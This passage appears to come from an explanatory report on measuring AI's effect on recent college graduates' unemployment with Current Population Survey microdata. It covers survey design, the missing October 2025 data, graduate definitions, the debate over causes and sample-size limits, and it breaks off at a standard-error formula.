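# Measuring the effect of AI on jobs with the Current Population Survey: recent graduates, sample sizes and small changes

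## The Current Population Survey and how it counts unemployment

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses the answers to calculate the official unemployment rate. Economists also use the individual records to study whether artificial intelligence is raising unemployment among new college graduates. This worry dates from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has grown as newer systems have become able to write software, draft reports and deal with customers, work that employers often give to junior staff.

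Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) report in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that the most consistent finding so far is falling employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, though economists dispute whether AI is the cause. Falling employment in an occupation does not necessarily raise unemployment, because a graduate who misses out on one kind of job may take another, go back to university or stop looking. Distinguishing these outcomes requires data that cover people without jobs.

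Government figures on unemployment benefit claims come out weekly, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that benefit records cover only people who applied. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, lists groups who often cannot claim, among them independent contractors and job-seekers without recent employment, who include many new graduates. Employers also file quarterly wage records, which let researchers follow a worker from one employer to the next. Beech notes that these records arrive four to six months late and give the worker's industry but not the occupation. They also leave out graduates who have never had a job.

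The CPS includes people who have never worked, and its sample represents the whole country. The Census Bureau releases the anonymised individual records, known as microdata, within weeks. It scheduled even the delayed January 2026 file for release on 12 February, 26 days after the end of the week the questions covered.

### From a sampled address to a published rate

The Census Bureau divides the country into 1,983 areas, each a county or a group of neighbouring counties, and selects 863 of them, always including the most populous. Within those areas it samples addresses rather than people, using its master list of US living quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey* sets out how precisely the sample is meant to estimate the number of unemployed people in the nation and in each state. It has no precision target for young graduates,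 so the number of them in the sample is a by-product of a design made for other estimates. The current sample, drawn with the help of the 2020 census, gradually replaced the old one between April 2025 and July 2026, and the agency expected the switch to have a negligible effect on published figures.

An address stays in the survey for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more. One that enters in June 2026, for example, is surveyed from June to September in both 2026 and 2027. In any month, one-eighth of the sample is at each of the eight interview stages. According to the design chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, 75 per cent of the sample is common to two consecutive months, and 50 per cent to the same month in two consecutive years. This overlap makes estimates of change steadier. It also means that one graduate can appear three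 times in the data for June, July and August, which provides less information than interviews with three different graduates.

Interviewers ask about a single reference week, normally the Sunday-to-Saturday week that includes the 12th of the month, and begin interviewing the week after. They usually visit a household in its first month in the survey, prefer to visit in its fifth, and telephone in the others. According to the data-sources chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, they look for one responsible person in the household to answer for every member aged 15 or over. For a graduate living at home, that person may well be a parent, who may not know whether the graduate applied for any jobs in the past month.

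Each respondent has a weight, which is the number of people in the population he or she represents. The weight starts from the chance of selection, which ranges by state from roughly 1 in 200 households to 1 in 3,000, according to the handbook. Statisticians then raise the weights of households that responded to make up for those that did not, and scale the totals to match independent estimates of the population. The Census Bureau updates those estimates every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) covers the latest update. An update can change the estimated number of young graduates between December and January even if the labour market has not changed. Rates move much less, because the update affects both the numerator and the denominator.

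A group's unemployment rate is the total weight of its unemployed members divided by the total weight of its members in the labour force, both employed and unemployed. Suppose a group's labour force consists of two employed people, with weights of 3,000 and 3,500, and one unemployed person, with a weight of 4,500. The group's unemployment rate is 4,500 divided by 11,000, or 41 per cent. Without weights, it would be 33 per cent.

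### One graduate, four interviews

Ruth is an invented graduate, aged 23, who finished a bachelor's degree in May 2026 and lives with her parents at an address that entered the sample in June. She spends the reference week, 7 to 13 June, at an unpaid internship and applies for two jobs in the evenings.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* counts Ruth as employed if, during the reference week, she did at least one hour of paid work, did at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business, or was temporarily absent from a job. An unpaid internship does not count as employment. She is unemployed if she had no job that week, was available to take one, and made at least one active effort to find one in the four weeks ending with that week. (People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them do not need to search.) An effort is active if it could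 lead to a job offer without any further step by the job-seeker. Sending an application and asking friends on social media for leads both qualify. Ruth counts as unemployed in June, whether or not she could claim unemployment benefits.

By the July interview, Ruth has had no replies and has stopped applying. She still reads job listings most days and has started an online course. Both count as passive search under the official definitions, because neither could lead to an offer unless she did something more, so she is now outside the labour force. She will tell the interviewer that she wants a job, and wider measures of joblessness use that answer. But the official unemployment rate excludes her from both the number of unemployed people and the labour force that number is divided by. If many graduates did the same, their unemployment rate would fall.

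A recent graduate who works one four-hour shift in a café during the August reference week is employed, and she counts the same in the unemployment rate as a classmate with a full-time engineering job. The microdata record hours and occupation, so researchers can use them to tell the two apart.

By September, Ruth has signed a contract for an analyst's job that starts in October. She has left her job at the café and has not looked for any other work. People waiting to start a job count as unemployed only if they actively searched for work in the past four weeks. Ruth is therefore classified as outside the labour force, as she was in July, even though her prospects are better than at any point in the summer.

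If AI led graduates to stop looking for work, or to settle for a few hours of work in a café, the official unemployment rate could therefore stay the same or even fall. It helps to look also at the share of graduates who have jobs and the kinds of jobs they have.

The survey also records why people are unemployed, but its published count of "new entrants" is a poor guide to the number of unemployed graduates. New entrants are unemployed people who have never worked and are looking for their first job. If Ruth had worked as a lifeguard during her student summers, she would have been a "reentrant" in June. New entrants also complicate comparisons between occupations, because they have no previous occupation to record.

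### Graduates who move, and students in dormitories

Ruth leaves home in October for her new job in another city. When the interviewer returns to her parents' address in June 2027, the household will report that she has moved out, and the interviewer will take her off the list of residents. Interviewers do not follow her to her new flat, so researchers cannot compare her answers in June 2026 with her answers a year later. The survey still represents graduates who have moved, because her new flat has its own chance of selection, as does every other address in the country.

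Losing people who move does limited harm to a comparison of all graduates in one summer with all graduates in another. It matters much more for studies that link a person's records over time, because moving and finding work often go together. The linked sample loses graduates who leave for a job but keeps those still at home and looking, so it will probably make the first year after university look harder than it was.

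The Bureau of Labor Statistics dropped college dormitories from the sample in late 2017, citing cost and operational considerations. Interviewers normally list a student who lives in a dormitory as a member of the parents' household, so a final-year student in Boston may appear in the April data at an address in Ohio. After graduation, the parents may continue to list the graduate at that address or report that the graduate has left. A student who rents a flat off campus can enter the sample at the flat. Housing arrangements, as well as the job market, therefore affect where a graduate appears in the data and for how many months in a row.

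### What the monthly questions leave out

Interviewers record each household member's highest level of education, but the basic monthly questionnaire does not establish when a person graduated or what they studied. Researchers therefore cannot use it to identify the class of 2026 or to compare computer science graduates with nursing graduates. Instead, they usually look at people in a certain age range who have a bachelor's degree, and the choice of range affects the results.

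The basic survey also does not record whether people or their employers use AI at work. Dominski and colleagues note that this is true of most representative labour statistics. They and others instead give each occupation a score for how much of its work AI could do. Two graduates in the same occupation get the same score even if one employer has reorganised its office around AI and the other has banned it.

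The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes three short monthly questions about whether workers use generative AI in their jobs, how often, and something about their employer. A letter published by Senator Young's office urged the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to add more AI questions to their surveys and named the CPS as one candidate. The agencies have not committed to doing so. In its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, published in April 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions measuring AI's effect on the labour force only near the end, as an opportunity for a larger redesign in the coming years.

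Other surveys are adding questions about AI sooner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed in July to add them to the American Time Use Survey, and FedScoop (2026) reported that they would run for two years from January 2027. That survey takes its participants from households that have finished their CPS interviews, so researchers should be able to link the answers to earlier employment records, though only for several thousand people a year. The Census Bureau has already asked about AI in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, about 55 per cent of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. That figure covers only people who have work, so it cannot show whether AI kept anyone else from getting a job.

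### The missing month of October 2025

The Census Bureau suspended all work on the CPS during the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and interviewers did not later ask about October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that there are no estimates or microdata file for that month.

The rotation of addresses continued regardless. Households due to start in October gave their first interview in November, together with those due to start in November, so a quarter of the November sample was new to the survey, instead of the usual eighth. Households due for their eighth and last interview in October never gave it. The official weighting method also uses the previous month's answers from households in both samples. For November, the statisticians had to use September's answers instead, and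 only half the sample overlapped with September's. These changes made the November figures less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the national unemployment rate would have to change by 0.26 percentage points from September to November to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 points for a one-month change in September. The effect of the altered weighting was negligible by December.

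For its official statistics, the agency computed the 2025 annual averages from the eleven months other than October and published no figures for the fourth quarter. Leaving October out has little effect on an annual average. If a group's unemployment rate had been 6 per cent in each of the eleven months and would have been 5 per cent in October, the omission would raise the average from 5.92 to 6.00 per cent.

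The effect of the missing October 2025 data on research depends on the study's design. Dominski and colleagues compare the first two quarters of 2023 with the same quarters of 2026, so their three-year comparison needs no October data. They also estimate a second model on every quarter from 2023 to 2026, and there the last quarter of 2025 can contain only November and December interviews. Comparing one summer with another also avoids the gap. Studies that follow people from month to month are affected most, since they lose the changes from September to October and from October to November. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, point out that any measure comparing a person's answers with those from twelve months earlier is also missing for October 2026.

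### Falling response and the planned internet questionnaire

The survey's response rate had been falling for years before the shutdown. This rate is the number of completed household interviews divided by the number of eligible housing units. According to Miller and Pitts, it was 90 per cent in 2013, 82 per cent in February 2020 and below 70 per cent in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports an average of 68.4 per cent for the twelve months before November 2025 and 64.0 per cent in November itself, the lowest on record. By February 2026 the rate had recovered to 3 percentage points below its September level.

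Miller and Pitts doubt that the recovery is sound. They grouped households by when they joined the survey and found that those recruited after the shutdown responded at rates below the previous trend in 12 of 13 observations. Households recruited earlier kept the average higher, and the last of them leave the sample by January 2027.

When fewer households respond, the sample includes fewer graduates. The handbook's 2018 figures show about 54,000 completed household interviews a month, covering 105,000 people aged 16 and over. At a response rate of 68.4 per cent, 60,000 eligible households yield about 41,000 interviews, or roughly 80,000 people if the number of people per household is unchanged. According to the April 2026 report to Congress, one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and a change in fewer than 50 answers could move the national unemployment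 rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The sample was also due to shrink. Bloomberg Law's *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints* (2024) quoted the agency's commissioner at the time, Erika McEntarfer, on a plan to cut 5,000 households starting in 2025, leaving 55,000. The April 2026 report nevertheless gives the 2026 sample as 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population has grown 61 per cent since then.

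Nonresponse adds noise by shrinking the sample, and it can also bias the results. Miller and Pitts cite a 2021 study by Cai and Baker, who found that people who had been unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. That would make the measured unemployment rate too low. A constant bias would cancel out in a comparison of 2026 with 2023, but one that grew as response fell would hide part of any real increase. On its *CPS Response Rates* page, revised in October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics maintains that the estimates have remained reliable, but concedes that a further decline in response would gradually make it harder for the survey to detect change, especially in small groups.

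The agencies' main remedy is to let people answer online. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2023 Modernization Efforts* gave 2027 as the target date. A first field test in 2025 covered 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished their eight interviews. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) lists the next test for July to October 2026. In April the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Congress that no test so far had been large enough to show whether people answer differently online. It asked for a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, part of a plan costing about $60 million a year. Online answers would enter the official figures in the plan's third year, which would miss the 2027 target. The Census Bureau (2026) announced in late October that it would hold a public webinar on changes to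 the modernisation effort.

The switch to online collection could disturb the figures for graduates more than those for most other groups. Interviewers currently listen to what a person did to look for work and pick the matching category, which determines whether the person counts as unemployed or outside the labour force. Online, respondents will have to choose the category themselves. The mix of people who respond may also change. When the Census Bureau tested internet response in another of its surveys in 2011, the people who used it tended to be younger and better educated. Either change could cause a jump in graduate unemployment in the first months of online collection, and without a parallel survey nobody could distinguish that jump from a real change in the job market.

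## Definitions of a recent graduate and the trends each one shows

In October 2024, the unemployment rate for young graduates in the CPS was about 5, 7.5 or 15 per cent, depending on whom the researcher counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *College Enrollment and Work Activity of Recent High School and College Graduates* (2025) gives the highest rate, 15.3 per cent, for people in their twenties who had earned a bachelor's degree in 2024. It also gives rates of 7.9 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women among all 16- to 24-year-olds who had at least a bachelor's degree and were not in school. The lowest rate, 4.9 per cent, comes from *Class of 2026* (2026), a series of posts by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. This rate covers graduates aged 22 to 27 and is an average over the twelve months ending in October 2024.

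These rates differ, but none is wrong. The monthly data do not include graduation dates, so researchers approximate "recent graduate" using different combinations of age, degree and enrolment.

Much of the news coverage relies on a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, in which a recent graduate is anyone aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. According to Poleg's *Graduate unemployment*, which charts the series, the New York Fed leaves out people currently in school, compares graduates with all workers aged 16 to 65, and publishes seasonally adjusted three-month averages. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, limit the group to people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled. The 15.3 per cent figure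 comes from a supplement to the CPS, a set of extra questions about enrolment and recent degrees that interviewers ask each October.

| Source | Ages | Degree | Current students | Months used | Latest unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | 22–27 | Bachelor's or higher | Excluded | Three-month average, seasonally adjusted | 5.7% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Fairlie and Wu | 22–25 | Bachelor's as highest degree | Excluded | June, July and August, compared with earlier summers | See *The study of graduates in summer 2026* |
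| Economic Policy Institute | 22–27 | Bachelor's as highest degree | Included | 12-month average | 5.3% (year to March 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, October supplement | 20–29 | Bachelor's earned that year | Included | One month | 15.3% (October 2024) |

### How each choice changes the rate

A 27-year-old with a bachelor's degree has typically been out of university for about five years, and their risk of unemployment is closer to an experienced worker's than to a new graduate's. Suppose a graduate labour force has equal numbers at each age, and all the 22-year-olds are new graduates. Employers cut junior hiring, and the unemployment rate of the 22-year-olds rises from 12 to 18 per cent, while the rate for everyone older stays at 4 per cent. The rate for ages 22 to 25 then rises from 6.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the rate for ages 22 to 27 rises from 5.3 to 6.3 per cent. The wider band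 has 50 per cent more respondents, which makes its rate steadier, but its rate rises by only one point when the rate for new graduates rises by six.

The New York Fed's group also includes people with master's, law and other advanced degrees. In October 2024, the unemployment rate among people in their twenties who had earned an advanced degree that year was 8.4 per cent, a little over half the rate for new bachelor's graduates, so including them probably lowers the group's unemployment rate. They can also move the series when employment among new bachelor's graduates is steady. The share of new advanced-degree holders with a job fell by 9.8 percentage points in a year, to 74.7 per cent, while the share among new bachelor's graduates hardly changed. The degree rule also affects graduates who return to university because they cannot find work. They rejoin the New York Fed's group when they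 finish a master's degree, but are then permanently excluded from Fairlie and Wu's.

A quarter of the people who earned a bachelor's degree in 2024 were studying again by October. Of these students, 46.1 per cent had a job, compared with 77.5 per cent of the new graduates who had left education. Including students therefore lowers the employed share. The effect on the unemployment rate is harder to predict, because the rate excludes students who have no job and are not looking for one. The Economic Policy Institute keeps students in the group and says in the third post of its series that its results hold with or without them.

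The enrolment rule excludes far fewer students in summer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *School enrollment* page, people on summer vacation do not count as enrolled, even if they will return in the autumn. A graduate who looks for temporary work in July before starting a master's course in September therefore counts as unemployed and not enrolled, and Fairlie and Wu's group includes her until her course begins. Graduates like her raise the measured unemployment rate every summer, but this distorts comparisons between summers only if the number going on to further study changes. The rule is also hard to apply to earlier data, because the monthly enrolment question did not cover people up to the age of 54 until 2013.

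Fairlie and Wu report that unemployment among young graduates in earlier years was nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. The New York Fed removes the usual summer rise by seasonal adjustment. The Economic Policy Institute averages over twelve months, so every figure normally contains one whole summer. But a 12-month average also hides most of a short shock. In the invented example above, a one-point rise in the 22-to-27 group that lasted only for the three summer months would raise the average by a quarter of a point.

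Long averages are also slow to show changes. The institute's figure for March 2026 uses interviews from April 2025 to March 2026, all before most of the class of 2026 had graduated. A three-month average ending in June 2026 includes only one month in which most of that class had left university. To see the class of 2026 clearly, a researcher has to look at the summer months alone, as Fairlie and Wu do, and accept the noise of a small sample.

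### No official figure for the class of 2025

The October supplement avoids most of these problems because it includes direct questions about recent degrees, so it would have been the natural source for the class of 2025. In *A Missing Piece*, an article for IPUMS, which distributes survey microdata to researchers, Rodgers reported that the supplement was due in October 2025, when the government shutdown stopped the survey. Neither agency had announced what had happened to the supplement. But interviewers ask its questions in the same interview as the monthly ones, and Rodgers was confident that they had collected no education data. The new school enrolment tables that the Census Bureau (2026) released in May are consistent with that conclusion, since they are based on the October 2024 supplement.

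The class of 2025 therefore has no official unemployment rate for its first autumn, and a later survey cannot fully supply one. The supplement asks whether people were enrolled a year earlier, but the answer would not show whether a graduate was working or looking for work in October 2025. The most recent official rate is for the class of 2024, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 22 April 2025. It had changed little from the year before. On the same timetable, the rate for the class of 2026 would appear in spring 2027, and the most recent earlier class to compare it with would be the class of 2024.

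### Graduates whom the unemployment rate leaves out

Even the supplement's 15.3 per cent unemployment rate covers only some of the new graduates without jobs. The published figures imply that, in October 2024, about 157,000 of that year's bachelor's graduates were unemployed and about 220,000 were outside the labour force. Many in the second group were studying. Others may have wanted work but not looked for it in the previous four weeks, and the official definition of unemployment generally requires a search in that period.

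Fairlie and Wu use the term "sidelined unemployed" for people outside the labour force who say they want a job but are not actively searching. They mention graduates who are still leaving university, moving house or about to start their search. Including the sidelined unemployed raises the unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly two percentage points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own wider measures. U-4 adds "discouraged" workers, who want a job, are available and have searched in the past year, but have stopped because they think there is no work for them. U-5 also adds everyone else who wants a job, is available and has searched in the past year. U-6 also adds people who work part-time because they cannot get full-time hours.

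The sidelined measure differs from these because it does not require a job search in the past year. Ruth, the invented graduate from the previous section, applied for jobs in June and had stopped by July. If she was still available for work in July, both U-5 and the sidelined measure would include her. A classmate who wants a job but has been too busy with final exams and moving house to apply would count as sidelined but would not appear in U-5. In August, Ruth worked a four-hour café shift. If she wanted full-time work and could not find it, U-6 would include her, but the sidelined measure would not, because she had a job.

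The sidelined measure probably includes some people who would turn down most offers, because saying you want a job takes less effort than applying for one. Every June, it will also include graduates who have finished exams but not yet started looking for work, regardless of AI. The measure is most useful for checking whether people have given up looking for work when the unemployment rate is steady.

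The table below follows 1,000 hypothetical graduates. The wider rate includes sidelined graduates in the labour force, as U-5 does with the people it adds.

| | Starting point | Fewer jobs, less searching | Same jobs, more searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 846 | 799 | 846 |
| Unemployed | 54 | 51 | 74 |
| Sidelined | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Do not want a job | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Official unemployment rate | 6.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
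| Rate including the sidelined | 8.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Employed share of all graduates | 84.6% | 79.9% | 84.6% |

In the middle column, 47 fewer graduates have jobs, but the official unemployment rate is unchanged because the number looking for work has also fallen. In the last column, nobody has lost a job, but the rate has risen by two points because graduates who had not been looking for work have started to apply.

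The unemployment rate can change because people enter or leave the labour force. The national rate fell to 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026) attributes the fall to more than 200,000 unemployed people leaving the labour force. The Economic Policy Institute found that unemployment among young graduates has risen mostly because more of them are in the labour force, while the share with a job has held steady since 2024. That is still bad news for the extra job-seekers, but it is hard to reconcile with AI putting large numbers of graduates out of work.

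None of these rates shows how many graduates settle for full-time jobs that do not require a degree. The New York Fed tracks this separately, and Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, puts the share at about 41 per cent of employed recent graduates. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the share has risen slightly over three years but was higher as recently as 2017.

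### The New York Fed series and the case that AI was responsible

In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates typically had a lower unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole. The gap was widest in mid-2010, when, according to Olson, about 7 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with nearly 10 per cent of all workers. The recession had hit construction and manufacturing hardest, which employ many people without degrees.

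Unemployment is now higher among recent graduates than among all workers. The New York Fed puts the rate for recent graduates at 5.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Olson, who charted the bank's data, gives 5.6 per cent for early 2026, against 4.2 per cent for all workers, the widest gap since the series began in 1990. The bank may revise recent months, so figures taken at different times can differ slightly. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, 2026) also gives 5.6 per cent, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Unemployment was higher still, at 7.2 per cent, among people of the same age without degrees.

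The consultancy Oxford Economics made an early and influential case that AI was contributing to higher unemployment among recent graduates. Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) reported the firm's main comparison, which was that unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree was close to 6 per cent over the three months to April 2025, against just above 4 per cent for the workforce. CBS News' *Rising number of college grads are unemployed, new research shows* reported the firm's finding that recent graduates made up 5 per cent of the labour force but 12 per cent of the rise in unemployment since mid-2023. Matthew Martin, the economist who wrote the study, suggested to Axios that AI was making experienced staff more productive, so employers needed fewer juniors.

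Oxford Economics' own summary, *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), was more cautious than the headlines. It attributes the rise in graduate unemployment mainly to a structural shift in hiring by technology companies while the supply of graduates was growing strongly. Part of it was a return to normal after the post-pandemic hiring surge. The summary mentions AI after these causes, and says only that there were "signs" of its effect. The firm also found that graduates were neither leaving the labour force nor moving into jobs below their qualifications in greater numbers, which it took to mean that they were still searching for the same kinds of work.

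The 6 per cent figure was also a high reading in a volatile series. Ma (2025), in *Gen Z job crisis*, reported from the New York Fed's data that unemployment among recent graduates was 4.8 per cent in June 2025, two months later, against 4.0 per cent for all workers. The Economic Policy Institute's 12-month average fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent over the same months. Oxford Economics may have processed the data slightly differently, but a difference of more than a percentage point in two months is a reason not to rely heavily on one quarter.

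Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis for Indiana University, replicated the New York Fed's charts from CPS microdata. In the replication, the June 2025 unemployment rate was 4.6 per cent for graduates and 4.2 per cent for all workers, a gap of 0.4 points. The gap was 0.8 points in the figures Ma reported for the same month of the same survey.

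### The lines crossed before ChatGPT

Recent graduates lost their advantage in unemployment before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI probably did not cause the loss. Analysts disagree about when it happened. In the New York Fed's three-month averages, Ma found that graduates' unemployment rate first exceeded the overall rate in December 2014, at 5.6 against 5.5 per cent. The two rates then traded places for several years, and the graduates' rate has been consistently higher since the pandemic. Olson averaged the gap over twelve months to remove these reversals and found that graduates have had the higher rate since February 2019. In the Economic Policy Institute's series, the two rates were equal in May and June 2019, and graduates have had the higher rate since July 2019.

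Raderman, in a guest post for the think tank Employ America, gives several arguments against blaming AI, the first being that recent graduates began losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. By his reckoning, they have generally had a higher unemployment rate than all workers since late 2018. In the summer of 2021, the share of recent graduates with a job exceeded the share among all workers by 12.1 percentage points. That lead had fallen by 0.6 points when ChatGPT appeared, and it fell by another point over the following year. Raderman doubts that AI caused the faster fall, because only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI in September 2023.

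The date when recent graduates' unemployment rate crossed the overall rate doesn't show which of the two moved, but the Economic Policy Institute's monthly figures do. Between March 2016 and February 2020, the graduates' rate fell from 4.2 to 3.8 per cent, while the overall rate fell from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent. Graduates lost their advantage mainly because a strong job market helped everyone else more. From July 2023 to March 2026, the graduates' rate rose from 4.0 to 5.3 per cent and the overall rate from 3.6 to 4.3 per cent. The earlier period shows that graduates can lose ground without AI, but its explanation need not apply to the later period, when both rates rose.

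Someone who blames AI could therefore accept the evidence about 2019 and argue only that AI has widened the gap since then. The gap was 0.5 points in November 2022, 0.4 in July 2023 and 1.0 by August 2024. It was 1.0 again in March 2026. On this measure, all of the widening happened in about a year, and the gap grew no further while AI systems became far more capable and more firms adopted them. However, Olson's average of the New York Fed's gap rose to a record 1.4 points in 2026. The two groups cover the same ages and differ mainly in whether they include students and people with advanced degrees, so the definition affects whether the gap appears to have stopped growing.

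Raderman also tested whether unemployment had risen most among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, as it should have if AI were responsible. Between 2017–18 and 2023, unemployment rose among graduates in computer science, computer engineering and chemistry, but it fell among those in mathematics, accounting and business analytics, which are also highly exposed. Raderman then compared industries in which more than 10 per cent of firms used AI with the rest. Employment of recent graduates had been growing more slowly in the AI-using industries before ChatGPT, but has kept pace since. The figures on subjects end in 2023, when by Raderman's account hardly any firms used AI, so they are weak evidence about 2026. The industry comparison runs into 2025, but it counts a whole industry as AI-using when as many as nine in ten of its firms may not use AI.

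### Young workers without degrees

Comparing people in their twenties with all workers is awkward because most of the workforce is older and more experienced. Waldron points out that the workforce has also been ageing, which can shift the comparison even if nothing changes for the young. He prefers to compare graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who have no four-year degree.

Most of the change in that comparison also came before generative AI. The unemployment rate for young people without degrees was 3.8 percentage points higher than for graduates in 2006, 2.4 points higher in 2019 and 1.9 points higher in the first half of 2025. About three-quarters of the narrowing had happened by 2019, and Waldron found that the gap held steady from 2023 to 2025.

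He also argues that the gap narrowed more because of changes in who is looking for work than because of changes in who has a job. Between 2006 and 2025, labour force participation fell from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent among young people without degrees, but only from 86.3 to 85.5 per cent among graduates. If the people who left the labour force would otherwise have been unemployed, their departure lowered the unemployment rate for non-graduates and made graduates look worse by comparison.

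A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large enough to explain the narrowing. If all the missing people are counted as job-seekers, Waldron's unemployment rates for June 2025 rise from 7.0 to about 10.1 per cent for those without a degree and from 4.6 to about 5.5 per cent for those with one. The gap grows by 2.2 points, more than the 1.9 points by which it had narrowed since 2006. This is an upper limit, because some of the missing people might otherwise have had jobs, and their absence would then have had little effect on the unemployment rate. Waldron found that those without degrees were more likely than before to give illness, disability or "other" reasons for not working, and that discouragement about job prospects was not the cause.

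His comparison of employment does not depend on that assumption. The share with a job was 10.6 percentage points higher among graduates than among young people without degrees in 2006 and 10.7 points higher in the first half of 2025, so graduates had kept their lead in employment.

The Economic Policy Institute extends the comparison into 2026 and argues that unemployment has risen in both groups. Young graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so if AI were the main cause, their unemployment should have risen faster. The institute reports an increase of 1.3 percentage points for graduates and 1.2 points for young people without degrees. But it measures the first from July 2023 and the second from March 2024, each close to the low point for its group. With a common starting month, its own figures give different answers:

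| Rise in unemployment to March 2026, in percentage points | Young graduates | Young people without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| From March 2023 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| From July 2023 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| From March 2024 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Graduates did worse than the comparison group when the change is measured from either starting month in 2023, but better when it is measured from March 2024. The institute is right that the weakness extends beyond graduates, which is evidence against AI being the only cause. But its figures do not show that the two groups suffered equally.

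### Several causes with the same timing

The Economic Policy Institute's preferred explanation is that employers of all kinds have been hiring less. In the second post of its series, the institute reports that monthly hires fell by 0.8 percentage points as a share of employment between 2023 and 2026, to a level last seen in 2013 and 2014. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, so overall unemployment has risen only slowly. A hiring slowdown hurts people who do not yet have a job. Hiring fell less in the industries where graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole, which would be unexpected if AI were the main reason.

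Other explanations fit the dates about as well. Raderman points to the rapid rise in interest rates in 2022, which led technology companies to lay off staff and hire fewer people shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Ma cites the growing supply of graduates, as the share of Americans with a bachelor's degree has risen from 25.6 per cent in 2000 to 37.5 per cent now. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) lists remote work, which makes inexperienced staff harder to supervise, and the schooling that recent graduates missed during the pandemic. The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025) shows that the rate at which unemployed young graduates find jobs has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have contributed.

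A trend can rule out some of the stronger claims. An unemployment rate of 5 or 6 per cent is not a collapse, and AI cannot have caused the lines to cross if they did so before it arrived. But falling demand for junior staff would raise the graduates' rate after 2022 whether the reason was AI, interest rates or remote work. A recovery elsewhere in the economy could also hide a real effect of AI. Separating these possibilities requires an estimate of what graduate unemployment would have been without AI, which the published series do not provide.

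## Sample size and the smallest change a summer of data can detect

Any estimate of AI's effect on graduate unemployment has to compare this year's graduates with another group or an earlier year. The CPS interviews so few graduates that chance differences between samples can be as large as the effect a researcher is looking for. On realistic assumptions, a comparison of two summers can reliably detect a rise in graduate unemployment from 7 per cent to a little over 9 per cent, but would usually miss a rise to 8 per cent.

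### From 60,000 households to 3,000 interviews

Each condition in Fairlie and Wu's definition of a recent graduate shrinks the sample, as does using only the three summer months. The first three rows of the table below use official figures. The other rows use round shares chosen for illustration, not counts from Fairlie and Wu's data.

| Group | Number in one month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 60,000 | Official sample size |
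| Households that complete an interview | 41,000 | Response rate of 68.4% |
| People aged 16 and over in those households | 80,000 | People per household in 2018 |
| Aged 22 to 25 | 5,000 | Assumes 1 in 16 |
| With a bachelor's as their highest degree | 1,300 | Assumes about a quarter |
| Not enrolled | 1,150 | Assumes almost nine in ten |
| In the labour force | 1,000 | Assumes almost nine in ten |

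Interviewing 1,000 graduates a month for three months gives 3,000 person-months, where a person-month is one respondent observed in one month. Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so the 1,000 graduates represent about 3.5 million. As a rough check, the October supplement's figures imply that about 1.03 million of the 2024 bachelor's graduates were in the labour force that autumn, so four such classes would total about 4 million. Excluding those who were studying again brings the total to 3.5 million or slightly less.

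If 7 per cent of these graduates are unemployed, the summer's rate depends on 210 interviews. One percentage point is 30 interviews.

### The standard error of one summer's rate

A different random sample of addresses would have produced a different number of unemployed graduates. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For an unemployment rate it is:

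standard error = √( d × p × (1 − p) / n )

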